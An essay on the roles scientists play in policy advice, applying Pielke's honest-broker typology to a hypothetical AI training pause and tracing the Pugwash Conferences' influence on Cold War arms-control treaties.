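# AI scientists in international policy: honest brokers or advocates

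## The four roles of scientists in policy, and how to judge their influence

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI), alone or in talks with one another, depend on scientists for much of what they know about what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and what might go wrong. Some of these scientists sit on panels that summarise the research. Others sign appeals for a ban, testify in parliaments or meet colleagues from rival countries in private. The argument over how far scientists should go in this kind of work is much older than AI. Most of it concerns whether an expert should set out evidence and options and leave the decision to others, or press for one decision.

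Suppose that a ministry preparing for treaty talks invites a machine-learning researcher to a meeting. She knows how companies build large AI systems, and she privately believes that governments should slow the biggest projects down. She could send the ministry her papers instead of attending. She could answer only its technical questions. She could lay out the measures open to it, including some it has not considered, with the likely results of each. Or she could tell the officials to slow the projects down. Her decision may affect both what the treaty says and her perceived neutrality, which is an audience's belief that an expert's statements do not depend on the policy the expert prefers.

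### Pielke's roles and the table behind them

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, named these four roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He illustrated them with the example of a sick child in an April 2007 column, collected in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015). Al Gore, the former US vice-president, had told Congress that parents whose baby has a fever go to the doctor and act on the doctor's advice. Pielke replied that a doctor can help in several ways. A *pure scientist* publishes a study showing that ibuprofen lowers fevers, which the parents may find in a journal. A *science arbiter* answers the parents' factual questions, such as how the risks of ibuprofen compare with those of acetaminophen. An *issue advocate* hands the parents a packet and says "give this to your child". An *honest broker of policy options* goes through the possible treatments, including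 waiting, and the range of consequences each might have.

An advocate tries to narrow the choice of policies, often to one, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen it. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015), Pielke compared the broker to a travel website, which lists the flights and lets the traveller pick. He admitted that the word "honest" confuses people. Advocates can be honest too; the word refers to the broker's commitment to showing what is possible. On a University of Colorado Boulder podcast (2023), he distinguished what policymakers could do from what scientists want them to do. He doubts that anyone remains a pure scientist beyond the first months of graduate school, because research money comes with expectations of relevance.

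The four roles follow from what an expert may believe about science and about democracy. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, describes these beliefs in *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), her critical review of the book for American Scientist. In the linear model of science, knowledge comes before action, so agreement on the facts should lead to agreement on policy. In the stakeholder model, scientists cannot treat policy-relevant research as free of values, and the needs of its users should influence how they produce it. The two views of democracy are named after James Madison, the fourth US president, and E. E. Schattschneider, a twentieth-century American political scientist. In the Madison view, interest groups compete, each using whatever knowledge helps it. In the Schattschneider view, experts clarify the alternatives and others choose among them.

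| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy as a contest of interests (Madison)** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Democracy as a choice among alternatives that experts clarify (Schattschneider)** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Pielke thinks a healthy democracy needs all four roles, and that an expert should choose among them by asking whether the people concerned share the relevant values and whether the scientific uncertainty is manageable. He illustrates this with a thought experiment, retold by Jasanoff, about some fifty people in an auditorium. If somebody shouts that a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, and the group needs to know where the storm is and how soon it will arrive. If the same people have to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of new knowledge will bring the two sides together.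 The Australian economist David Pannell summarized the point in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), writing that science can help with uncertainty but not with conflicting values.

In "tornado politics", an expert should act as a science arbiter if policymakers face a specific decision, and as a pure scientist if they don't. In "abortion politics", or where the science itself is in dispute, the expert should act as an issue advocate or an honest broker. Joe Roussos, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, notes in *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (2023) that Pielke considers the tornado case exceedingly rare. On most political questions, the expert must therefore choose between advocate and broker. Pielke gives little help with that choice, saying only that it depends on whether the expert wants to reduce the options or expand them.

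### Why Pielke prefers open advocacy to the stealth kind

Pielke calls advocacy noble and fundamental to democracy, but he objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, which he defines as an effort to reduce the scope of choice under the guise of purely scientific or technical advice. In the doctor example, how would the parents regard a factual answer about ibuprofen if they learned that the drug's maker had paid the doctor $50,000 last year?

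An audience can discount an open advocate and look for an opposing one, but it can't do this when the advocacy is disguised. The disguise also misdirects the debate, because people who dislike the policy have to attack the science to resist it. Pielke's main example is the fight over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book by the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg that disputed much environmental pessimism. *Scientific American* ran a series of attacks on it under a headline about science defending itself. *Devaluing Science*, Jonathan Adler's 2007 review of Pielke in The New Atlantis, reports that Pielke thought an accurate headline would have described one political perspective defending itself against another. The argument over Lomborg's errors obscured the argument over what environmental policy should be.

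Pielke argues that the longer-run harm is to science, because scientific conclusions will count for less and less in policymaking if people come to see them as an extension of scientists' politics. The fisheries scientist Robert Lackey agreed in *Scientists and Democracy* (2008) that advocacy presented as science damages both democracy and research. Whether trust will fall in this way is an empirical question, and case histories such as Lomborg's cannot settle it because they show bitter disputes but do not measure what the public believed before and after.

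It is also unclear whether stealth advocacy requires intent. Pielke's 2015 post describes the stealth advocate as an expert who "seeks to hide" an agenda, but later says that the expert's intent does not matter. He had just had lunch with two members of the US National Academy of Sciences who wanted to improve public understanding of their subject without taking a side. He replied that on an issue that is already political, each side has its own science, and one of them will end up using even a bare factual statement as ammunition. He may well be right, but if intent does not matter, anyone can accuse any scientist who states an inconvenient fact of stealth advocacy, and the scientist cannot rebut the charge by professing good faith.

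### A proposed pause, as each role would handle it

To make the differences easier to see, suppose the ministry in the example is considering a treaty that would pause all training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In training, a developer adjusts an AI system by running data through it, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can estimate the number before the system exists. The researcher might say any of the following.

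| Role | What she would say | What she would not say |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | "My paper on how test scores for hacking skill rise with training compute is in the journal." | Anything about the treaty |
| Science arbiter | Answers to the ministry's questions, with margins of error: how many companies could attempt a run of this size, whether inspectors could detect one, how far better algorithms would let a smaller run reach the same ability | Whether a pause is wise, or that the ministry has overlooked an alternative |
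| Issue advocate | "Adopt the pause at 10²⁶. I think the danger of losing control of such systems outweighs the benefits we would delay." | That licensing or doing nothing deserves equal consideration |
| Honest broker | "You could do nothing, require companies to report large runs, license them, make developers liable for damage, or pause for a fixed term or until systems pass agreed tests. Here is what each would probably do to the risks, to research and to countries that are behind." | Which option to take |
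| Stealth issue advocate | "The science shows that training above 10²⁶ operations is unsafe." | That the figure depends on how much risk she is willing to accept, or that she wants a pause |

The stealth advocate's sentence sounds like something an arbiter might say. Research could show that danger rises with compute, but not how much danger is too much. To choose a threshold, she has to weigh the harm of missing a real danger against the harm of a needless halt, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. A scientist who opposes the treaty might disguise advocacy in the same way, by telling the ministry that the evidence of danger is too uncertain to justify action, as if a given amount of uncertainty implied a policy. The New Atlantis review describes both habits in the climate debate, where some people exaggerate the consensus and others the doubt, but the real disagreement is about how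 much precaution is justified.

Under Pielke's rule, a pause counts as abortion politics because governments differ over how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against medical or economic gains, and over who should bear the loss if the leading companies have to stop. The technical uncertainty is also large. The arbiter's answers would still be useful to the ministry, since a pause that nobody can verify is a poor option on almost any set of values, but they could not settle whether the ministry should sign.

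Scientists can also speak up before any policy options have been proposed. Roussos adds a distinction here that Pielke's scheme lacks, between advocating attention to a problem ("the world is warming, take action") and advocating a policy ("implement a carbon tax"). The same person may do both, but the warning does not imply the tax. Roussos thinks most of Pielke's worries don't apply to someone who raises an alarm, though he grants that raising any alarm involves a judgement about what counts as harm. A researcher who tells the ministry that loss of control over AI is a serious risk makes "do nothing" harder to defend, as supporters of that option will notice, but she has not chosen the pause.

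### Objections to the typology

An honest broker has to leave most of the possible policies for any problem off the list of options. Roussos shows how values can influence that selection, using the minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the committee that advised the British government on Covid-19. In February 2020 SAGE discussed restrictions on travel and movement and set them aside as "draconian". That judgement combined a view about liberty with a forecast that the British would not tolerate such rules. The members, mostly medical scientists, had no special competence to make that forecast. By the second half of March the government was closing schools and moving towards a lockdown. Roussos suspects that the members didn't notice they were making a value judgement, and he calls the result subconscious issue advocacy. He is inferring a state of mind from minutes,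 but the word "draconian" does appear in them and the options did drop out of early consideration.

Pielke does not require an honest broker to list every policy option. The broker may clarify the choice without adding options, and may be unnecessary where competing advocacy groups together already cover them. He also concedes that one person can hardly do the job, because all experts have biases and rarely know everything relevant to an issue. He wrote in 2015, and repeated in *An introduction to The Honest Broker Framework*, that science arbitration and honest brokering are best done by committees, preferably authoritative bodies with good connections to policymakers.

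But SAGE was a committee, and almost all its members came from epidemiology, medicine and biomedical science, according to an analysis, reported by Roussos, of their listed professions across all its meetings in 2020 and 2021. Its early advice dealt only with physical health. A committee corrects for individual bias only where its members' biases differ. Even a broad committee may not be enough. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist Bruce Smith called an honest broker with no interests, agenda or prior values "a unicorn". He pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, is the kind of broad committee Pielke recommends, yet Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy.

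Pielke's own practice suggests an answer to Smith. He campaigns for a carbon tax and for reform of FIFA, football's governing body, and in his 2015 post he mentions doing so while helping a US National Research Council committee with arbitration and brokering. On this view, a scientist takes on a role for a particular occasion, and a broker can have opinions. The typology does not cover whether an audience that has heard someone campaign will later accept the same person as a broker.

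Jasanoff attacks the preference for widening choice. In Britain the Warnock committee of 1984 recommended allowing experiments on human embryos, under state regulation, for fourteen days after fertilisation and prohibiting them afterwards. This reduced a bitter conflict over values to one rule that most people could live with, and she thinks both science and the public gained. A red line for AI (a capability or use that governments would prohibit whatever its benefits) is the same kind of instrument. Pielke could answer that because the committee recommended its rule openly, it was an issue advocate with a mandate, which he need not object to. That answer works, but it requires him to abandon the idea that expert bodies do best by leaving the options open. Jasanoff also doubts that tornado and abortion politics stay separate. New knowledge about the climate has led people increasingly to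 condemn carbon-heavy habits they once regarded as matters of lifestyle. Better tests of AI systems might change people's views on some questions in the same way, though hardly on how much risk is worth running.

The last objection is that scientists would do better to stop pretending to be neutral. Taylor Dotson, a social scientist at New Mexico Tech, makes this case in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022), drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argues that all analysis serves somebody, so analysts should say whom theirs serves and use it to help opponents find a bargain. Dotson's model is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Companies in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists, who openly want to reduce this use, help those companies find affordable substitutes.

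Pielke does not object to disclosure, but he would reply that brokers are scarce, while political disputes seldom lack advocates. In the final chapter of his book, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he warns that issue advocacy threatens to crowd out the broker. Both men use the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, to support their case. Dotson credits the treaty to partisans who made substitutes available and so lowered the stakes. In a 2005 column, Pielke had cited the same substitutes as proof that new options can break a stalemate, which was his argument for brokers. In both accounts, someone offered a workable alternative, and whether that person had declared a side seems to have mattered less.

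### Measuring influence and its price

None of these writers explains how to tell whether a role worked. Judging that requires separate measures of the role's benefits and harms.

Influence has three levels. Scientists set the agenda when governments take up a problem they had ignored. They gain access when decision makers invite them in, commission their reports or consult them on drafts. They change the text when a treaty, law or official declaration contains something it would have lacked without them. These levels roughly match the "policy cycle" that Roussos borrows from political science, which runs from a problem's emergence through agenda-setting, policy options and a decision to implementation and evaluation. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, so a famous appeal can bring a subject to the attention of every minister in Europe without changing any law.

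Scientists can have access to policymakers without having much influence on them. In a 2011 column, Pielke recalls a dilemma that the sociologist Robert Merton described in the 1940s: advisers close to power are useful but lose the freedom to explore unwelcome options, while independent advisers keep that freedom but are not heard. His example is ADAM, an €18 million research project that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2009 to support its climate policy. He summarises research by Eva Lövbrand, which found that the project held its first workshop for policymakers in January 2008, two days after the European Commission had published its climate package, and attracted little interest. Officials later asked the researchers to focus on low targets for greenhouse gas concentrations, which the EU needed to defend in UN negotiations. The scientists had plenty of access, but officials used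 their work mainly to support a position they already held.

A role can also harm a scientist in three ways. She may lose access, when a government stops inviting her or sets up a rival source of advice. She may lose the trust of officials, the public or other scientists, which is affected by whether they see her as neutral. She may also face personal sanctions, such as dismissal, prosecution or a travel ban. Pielke predicted the first two harms for scientific institutions in July 2005, a month after eleven national academies had urged the leaders of the G8 countries to take specific climate measures. He wrote that academies that advocate risk losing stature, legitimacy and public money, and may come to look like another special interest, but it was too early for him to know whether this had happened to any of them.

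Not every such loss results from advocacy. According to Pielke, the CIA gave the George W. Bush administration equivocal intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and the White House set up its own analysts to get something firmer. The agency lost access because it declined to support a policy. In March 2009, six scientists and a civil-protection official played down the danger of an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. Six days later an earthquake killed 308 people, and the seven later faced trial, though none of them had been campaigning for anything. A loss counts against advocacy only if the advocacy caused it, and the best evidence of that is a statement or record from whoever imposed the loss.

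Influence is even harder to prove, because nobody can rerun a negotiation without the scientists. A government may adopt what experts proposed because they persuaded it, or because it already wanted the measure and found them convenient. Politicians have reasons to overstate the role of science, since, as The New Atlantis review argues, appealing to a neutral authority spares them from defending an unpopular decision as their own. Scientists and their funders also like to claim credit, and much of the relevant conversation happens in private. The strongest evidence therefore can be dated and comes from those who received the advice, such as successive drafts of a text, minutes, or testimony from officials with nothing to gain by flattering the experts.

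Smith would expect such evidence to be thin, because he thinks scientists play only a small part in policymaking. At a conference in Washington in 2003, he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to first for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists answered quickly, knew what Congress had to decide, and presented both sides fairly, because a lobbyist caught giving false information would be ruined. This is an anecdote about two people in one legislature, but if their attitude is common, advisers who lose their neutrality can keep their access as long as they stay accurate.

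A rival theory attributes more influence to scientists. In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described *epistemic communities*, networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence, values and a policy goal. He argued that governments turn to these networks when a problem is technically uncertain, and that the experts' influence lasts where members take posts in national administrations and international bodies. Pielke would class most of these experts as issue advocates, so if Haas is right, a shared policy goal can help make experts effective.

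## Pugwash and the Cold War scientists, 1955 to 1991

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are a series of meetings, begun in 1957, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to prevent nuclear war. They are the best-known example of track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people from rival states who have access to their governments but do not speak for them. Some organisers of talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists have taken Pugwash as a model. Another political scientist, Emanuel Adler, applied Haas's theory to nuclear arms control in the same 1992 issue of *International Organization* in which Haas set it out. Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard" through which experts in rival countries made and kept their connections, as Kraft and Sachse (2020) recall in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

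Admirers say Pugwash helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and that it influenced the thinking of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Critics called it a tool of Soviet foreign policy. In 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a British-based physicist and its first secretary general.

### From a manifesto to a private meeting

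On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to a packed hall in London. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, the American chemist Linus Pauling and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. They warned that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in "universal peril", urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". The manifesto was open issue advocacy, which Pielke does not object to.

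The organisers hoped to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American railway and steel magnate, had offered in July 1955 to pay for everything if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Russell had found that condition unacceptable, but he now took the money, insisting that the conference stay separate from Eaton's other activities.

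Twenty-two participants, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash in July 1957. In their closing statement they called for an end to the arms race and a suspension of bomb tests. Eric Burhop, a left-leaning Australian physicist who had helped Russell with the preparations, also attended. He, Russell and Rotblat agreed to leave him off the official list so that this first meeting would look more centrist.

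A small steering group, the Continuing Committee, met in London that December and chose three goals: to influence governments, to give scientists a channel of communication and to educate the public. It planned two kinds of conference: large public ones that would end with a declaration, and small private ones where people with influence at home could discuss the points on which disarmament talks kept failing, without having to issue a statement. By 1960 the committee had settled on the private kind for the time being. It chose the participants, often on a member's personal recommendation, and they came as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The leaders described the meetings as "private but not secret" because they sent the proceedings to past participants and heads of government but not to the press.

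One committee member, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, had worked on the American atomic bomb and edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In a 1959 letter to Rotblat, quoted in *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), he explained why the goals conflicted. Scientists who wanted to rouse world opinion could ignore suspicions about their respectability, but those who wanted to carry ideas between governments needed the trust of the "establishments". Rabinowitch thought the second task was much more important.

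Not everyone agreed with him. When the committee sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists, most of the Westerners who replied wanted small meetings on specific problems, while the overwhelming majority of Soviet respondents wanted large open ones aimed at public opinion. The response rate was 83 per cent in the Soviet Union and 20 per cent in the West, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran its own part of the survey, so the Soviet figures may reflect official policy more than what Soviet scientists privately thought.

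Pugwash was still not an honest broker in Pielke's sense, because its participants openly wanted to restrain nuclear weapons. They claimed neutrality between Washington and Moscow, which they could lose even while being scrupulous about the evidence, or keep while campaigning hard for a particular treaty.

### Eaton's money and other grounds for suspicion

Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, and he hosted a third at his lodge in 1959. His assistant Betty Royon ran the office at several meetings, where she and a colleague typed up the discussions overnight. Her staff in Cleveland sent out the 35,000 questionnaires. The one early conference without Eaton's help, at Baden in Austria, went badly, and Rotblat blamed poor organisation.

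Eaton, the scientists' patron, talked constantly to reporters. In a television interview in May 1958, he told Americans that their country's surveillance agencies were more extensive than Hitler's, including the Gestapo. He wanted the secretary of state dismissed. He corresponded with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, visited him in Moscow on the way to the third conference and praised him afterwards. In May 1960 Khrushchev wrecked a summit in Paris and publicly insulted President Eisenhower. The next day Khrushchev kept his plane waiting at Orly airport while he chatted with Eaton in front of the cameras for twenty minutes. Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize that summer.

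Eaton also held his own summer retreats at Pugwash, and neither he nor most journalists distinguished them from the scientists' conferences, so readers mistook his opinions for the scientists'. Rabinowitch complained that the coverage made them look like "Eaton's puppets". Early in 1960 the Ford Foundation refused the scientists a grant, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it assumed Eaton was already paying.

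The Soviet delegates' ties to their state were a more serious problem. They attended only with the permission of their political leaders, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, a translator who worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service, was always in the room. Delegates could sometimes speak more freely on a walk with one trusted Western colleague. Western governments interfered too, though a Western scientist could defy his government without losing his liberty. In the early 1960s the US State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, and in 1962 the British Foreign Office tried to influence who attended and what they would say.

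In May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence in American life, published a staff analysis claiming that communists had exploited the Pugwash conferences. The staff devoted twelve pages to Eaton, who they said had paid for the conferences out of sympathy for Soviet policies. They also accused Russell of setting an anti-American tone, but said far less about the scientists. Soviet hard-liners accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism. These attacks from both sides do not prove that Pugwash was neutral, because the critics may simply have disliked arms control.

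### How the leaders protected their access

In October 1960 Rabinowitch and the two other American members of the committee, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, published a letter in the *Bulletin* disowning Eaton. They wrote that he had neither started the conferences nor decided their topics, and that from then on he could attend only as a guest. The committee also took Royon's secretarial work away from her and gave it to Pavlichenko for the coming conference in Moscow. Sachse observes that the Americans were afraid of what people at home would call them, not of the KGB men at their meetings.

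Russell's colleagues considered several other names but failed to replace "Pugwash", because the Soviet members objected and the name was hard to forget. In his official history, Rotblat presented Eaton as one of several possible funders.

The leaders were also careful with the word "peace", which Western governments associated with Soviet propaganda, and they tried to invite Westerners from the political right as well as the left. Kraft and Sachse add that this did little to satisfy the critics. Rabinowitch's main rule was to avoid public statements that might seem to favor one side. When Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations in September 1959, Eaton cabled the committee asking it to endorse the plan at once. Rabinowitch refused. He thought the plan unrealistic, and he argued that scientists from both blocs would keep meeting only if they restrained themselves in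 public. He preferred narrower technical questions, on which physicists could claim some expertise.

Respectability cost the US Pugwash group money. The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the research on Pugwash in a study that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, has summarised. The US group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, but in most years it managed on about half of that, and in October 1965 it faced a shortfall of $9,000. The Ford Foundation then began to help, at one point giving about $20,000 a year. Eaton's departure may have made this funding possible, but the funding took five years to arrive.

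The Moscow conference provides the best evidence that suspicion reduced influence rather than merely embarrassing people. The committee had planned it for April 1960, a month before the Paris summit, but too few Americans with good government connections accepted. It tried again for September, but a presidential election campaign was under way, and several Americans withdrew because they expected attacks at home if they went. The scientists met at the end of November, after John F. Kennedy had won. Sachse suggests that an April meeting might have cleared up technical disagreements over the test ban and perhaps helped the summit. I doubt it would have helped the summit, because that failed over an American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down on 1 May.

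Access improved quickly after Moscow. Jerome Wiesner, an electronics expert, and the economist Walt Rostow both attended and then became advisers to Kennedy. Other senior government advisers, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, came to later meetings. Dropping Eaton may have helped. Wiesner had written to the committee in September that he and his colleagues had been working for two years to win government support, and that publicity about Eaton could spoil it. But the change of president came within weeks of his letter, and Kennedy's people were more open to the conferences than Eisenhower's had been. The Senate's 1961 analysis does not seem to have kept any of the advisers away.

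### Linus Pauling's open campaign

Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had signed the 1955 manifesto, began circulating a petition in May 1957 for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. When he presented it to the United Nations in January 1958, it had more than 9,000 signatures from over forty countries, and the total later passed 11,000.

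The petition rested on a claim about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion in the air spreads around the world. Pauling and his co-signers held that every addition to the world's radiation damages human health. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped create the hydrogen bomb, replied that the doses were too small to worry about. Researchers could not then measure the effect of such low doses directly, so both men were extrapolating. This was another case of inductive risk, because each man was also deciding which mistake would be worse. Pauling presented a disputed estimate with more confidence than the data allowed, but the policy he wanted was clear from his petition.

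In June 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd, of the same Senate subcommittee, ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped him collect the signatures. Pauling refused, saying they might suffer reprisals, even though he risked prison for contempt of Congress. He refused again in October, and the senators let the matter drop. The subcommittee later accused him of a consistent pro-Soviet bias.

The Pugwash committee met in London between the two hearings. According to its minutes, which Sachse cites, Wiesner warned that Pauling, one of the men who had called for the conferences, would bring unfavourable publicity and had better not come to Moscow. Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet member, had asked in June for a message of solidarity with Pauling, but his colleagues still thought it inappropriate. Rabinowitch had already written that private meetings could do very well without "Powells, Paulings, or even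 Harrison Browns".

Pauling lost the confidence of American insiders, but he could do without them because his method depended on public pressure. On 29 April 1962 he picketed the White House and then went inside for Kennedy's dinner for Nobel laureates. The invitation was no sign of influence, since Kennedy had resumed atmospheric tests four days before. The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced his Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the test ban came into force. *Life* magazine called the prize "a weird insult from Norway", and he left the California Institute of Technology soon afterwards, after years of friction over his politics. He suffered heavily for his activism, but this does not seem to have weakened the campaign, and the hearings gave it a great deal of publicity.

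### The 1963 test ban

Historians tracing Pugwash's influence face obstacles that Pauling's biographers do not. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists several, including the privacy of the meetings, the organisation's complicated structure and the lack of an institutional archive. Discretion made officials willing to attend, but it also left little written evidence of what they took home. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) judge that Pugwash arguably affected the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have affected policy directly. The test ban supports their tentative judgement about direct influence.

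The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The US government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed that each country accept sealed automatic seismic stations on its soil. These "black boxes" would record tremors without a resident foreign staff, and so reduce the number of inspections.

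Three months later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. This is unusually good evidence that the scientists changed a negotiating position, because the offer came after their proposal and appears in a head of government's own letter. But the Americans asked for eight to ten inspections, later seven, and neither side would move further. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It therefore needed no automatic stations, and the scientists' proposal did not affect its text.

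The Pugwash scientists did not supply the idea of a partial ban either. Eisenhower had suggested stopping atmospheric tests in 1959, and the Americans and British proposed a draft partial treaty in August 1962, a week before the Pugwash conference in London. The Cuban missile crisis that October gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to agree on something. I suspect that without Pugwash they would have signed much the same treaty, perhaps somewhat later. Public alarm over fallout probably influenced the treaty's contents more than Pugwash did, since it banned the tests that spread most of the fallout and allowed the rest. Pauling helped create that alarm, but many others had done so before him, including Japanese fishermen contaminated by an American test in 1954.

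Sachse rates the meetings more highly. She thinks the contacts they fostered, such as those between Wiesner and Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at Geneva, were instrumental in keeping the effort alive through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) describes the pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the pause in testing that had begun in 1958. Open Philanthropy was also impressed that people closely involved in the negotiations had credited Pugwash directly. But Wiesner and his colleagues had attended the conferences themselves, so their praise is partly praise of their own work. The scientists were not the only private channel, since Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, was also talking privately with Khrushchev in these years.

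In a 2011 article on scientists and the test ban, Rubinson argues that scientists on both sides, some of them at Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and so to make a complete ban impossible. If he is right, the insiders kept their governments' trust partly by accepting deterrence, which those governments most wanted to keep. That would also be a loss of influence, though Senate investigators would not have complained about it.

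### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

Pugwash has a better claim to credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles are interceptors designed to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s most Soviet scientists saw no reason to give up a weapon that would only protect people. American scientists had come to believe that such defenses would make both countries less safe. If one side built a shield, the other would add enough warheads to overwhelm it, because that was the cheapest response. Each side would also have a reason to fire first in a crisis, because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might stop the weaker retaliation of an enemy that had lost most of its missiles.

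Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, studied what happened next for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using archives in Moscow. The argument for Pugwash is that American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists that missile defences were dangerous, that the Soviet scientists took this view to their leaders, and that the leaders accepted limits because of it.

The evidence for the first step is good. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who saw him before and after thought that informal meetings in between had persuaded him. Those meetings took place outside the full Pugwash conferences but grew out of friendships that the conferences had made possible. When the first conference met in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else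 to discuss nuclear policy. They could read each other's journals, but an American article about American security was unlikely to convince a Soviet physicist that limits would also be good for the Soviet Union.

Soviet participants had personal and institutional routes to Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, and to the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, but hardly any record survives of a scientist using one to argue against missile defence. Evangelista and colleagues mention a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, then leader of the Soviet group, and Evangelista found it particularly valuable. But Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed, to persuade his government to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had good reason to claim a success.

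Kosygin's position in 1967 is a problem for the theory. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary urged him to limit missile defences. He answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. The delegation's head had supposedly been converted three years earlier, so either the scientists had not yet reached the prime minister or they had not convinced him.

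Several things could have changed the Soviet leaders' minds by 1972. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms agreement with the United States. Their engineers may also have come to doubt that the missile defences would work, in which case the Soviet Union would have lost little by giving them up. American officials were making the stability argument as well, before and during the official talks. But leaders who still believed in their defences were unlikely to give them up just for better relations. I think the two countries would probably have agreed on some limit without Pugwash, but the scientists made a strict one more likely. The treaty allowed each side only two defended sites, later reduced to one, and Soviet negotiators could accept that more easily if some of their own experts had spent eight years getting used to the idea.

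The accusations in Congress do not appear to have mattered here. American critics objected mainly to the Soviet delegates' closeness to their state, but an argument made at Pugwash could have reached the Kremlin only through those ties. A delegation of independent dissidents would have had no influence in Moscow, although it would have been much more acceptable to Washington.

Japanese Pugwash scientists cared most about abolishing nuclear weapons, and in the 1960s they objected that the American and Soviet delegates treated deterrence as the starting point of every discussion. The ABM Treaty also depended on deterrence, since its purpose was to leave each country able to destroy the other. Pugwash had given Soviet leaders a new option, but it had also made abolition harder to raise.

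### Gorbachev's advisers

Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. He singled out two advisers, Georgii Arbatov, an expert on the United States, and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had attended the conferences. Rubinson's review gives this account, which Open Philanthropy quotes. But Gorbachev said this in retirement, to the man who had run Pugwash, so he may have overstated its influence out of courtesy.

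According to Kraft and colleagues, Evangelista credits both Pugwash and an international movement of physicians with helping to prepare the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Velikhov's part is clearer in a smaller episode in 1986, when he helped arrange for American seismologists to place instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This was close to what the London conference had proposed in 1962, and it showed that Moscow would now accept foreign monitoring. But the Americans worked with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, not with Pugwash.

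By the 1980s, Pugwash was one of several influences on Soviet arms policy. Arbatov ran a state institute that studied the United States and would have met plenty of Americans without Pugwash. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the antinuclear movement as a whole heavily influenced Gorbachev, who also faced a failing economy and a ruinous military budget. Gorbachev would very probably have sought arms agreements without the scientists, but he might have had fewer people around him who had known their American counterparts for years and could tell him which proposals were serious.

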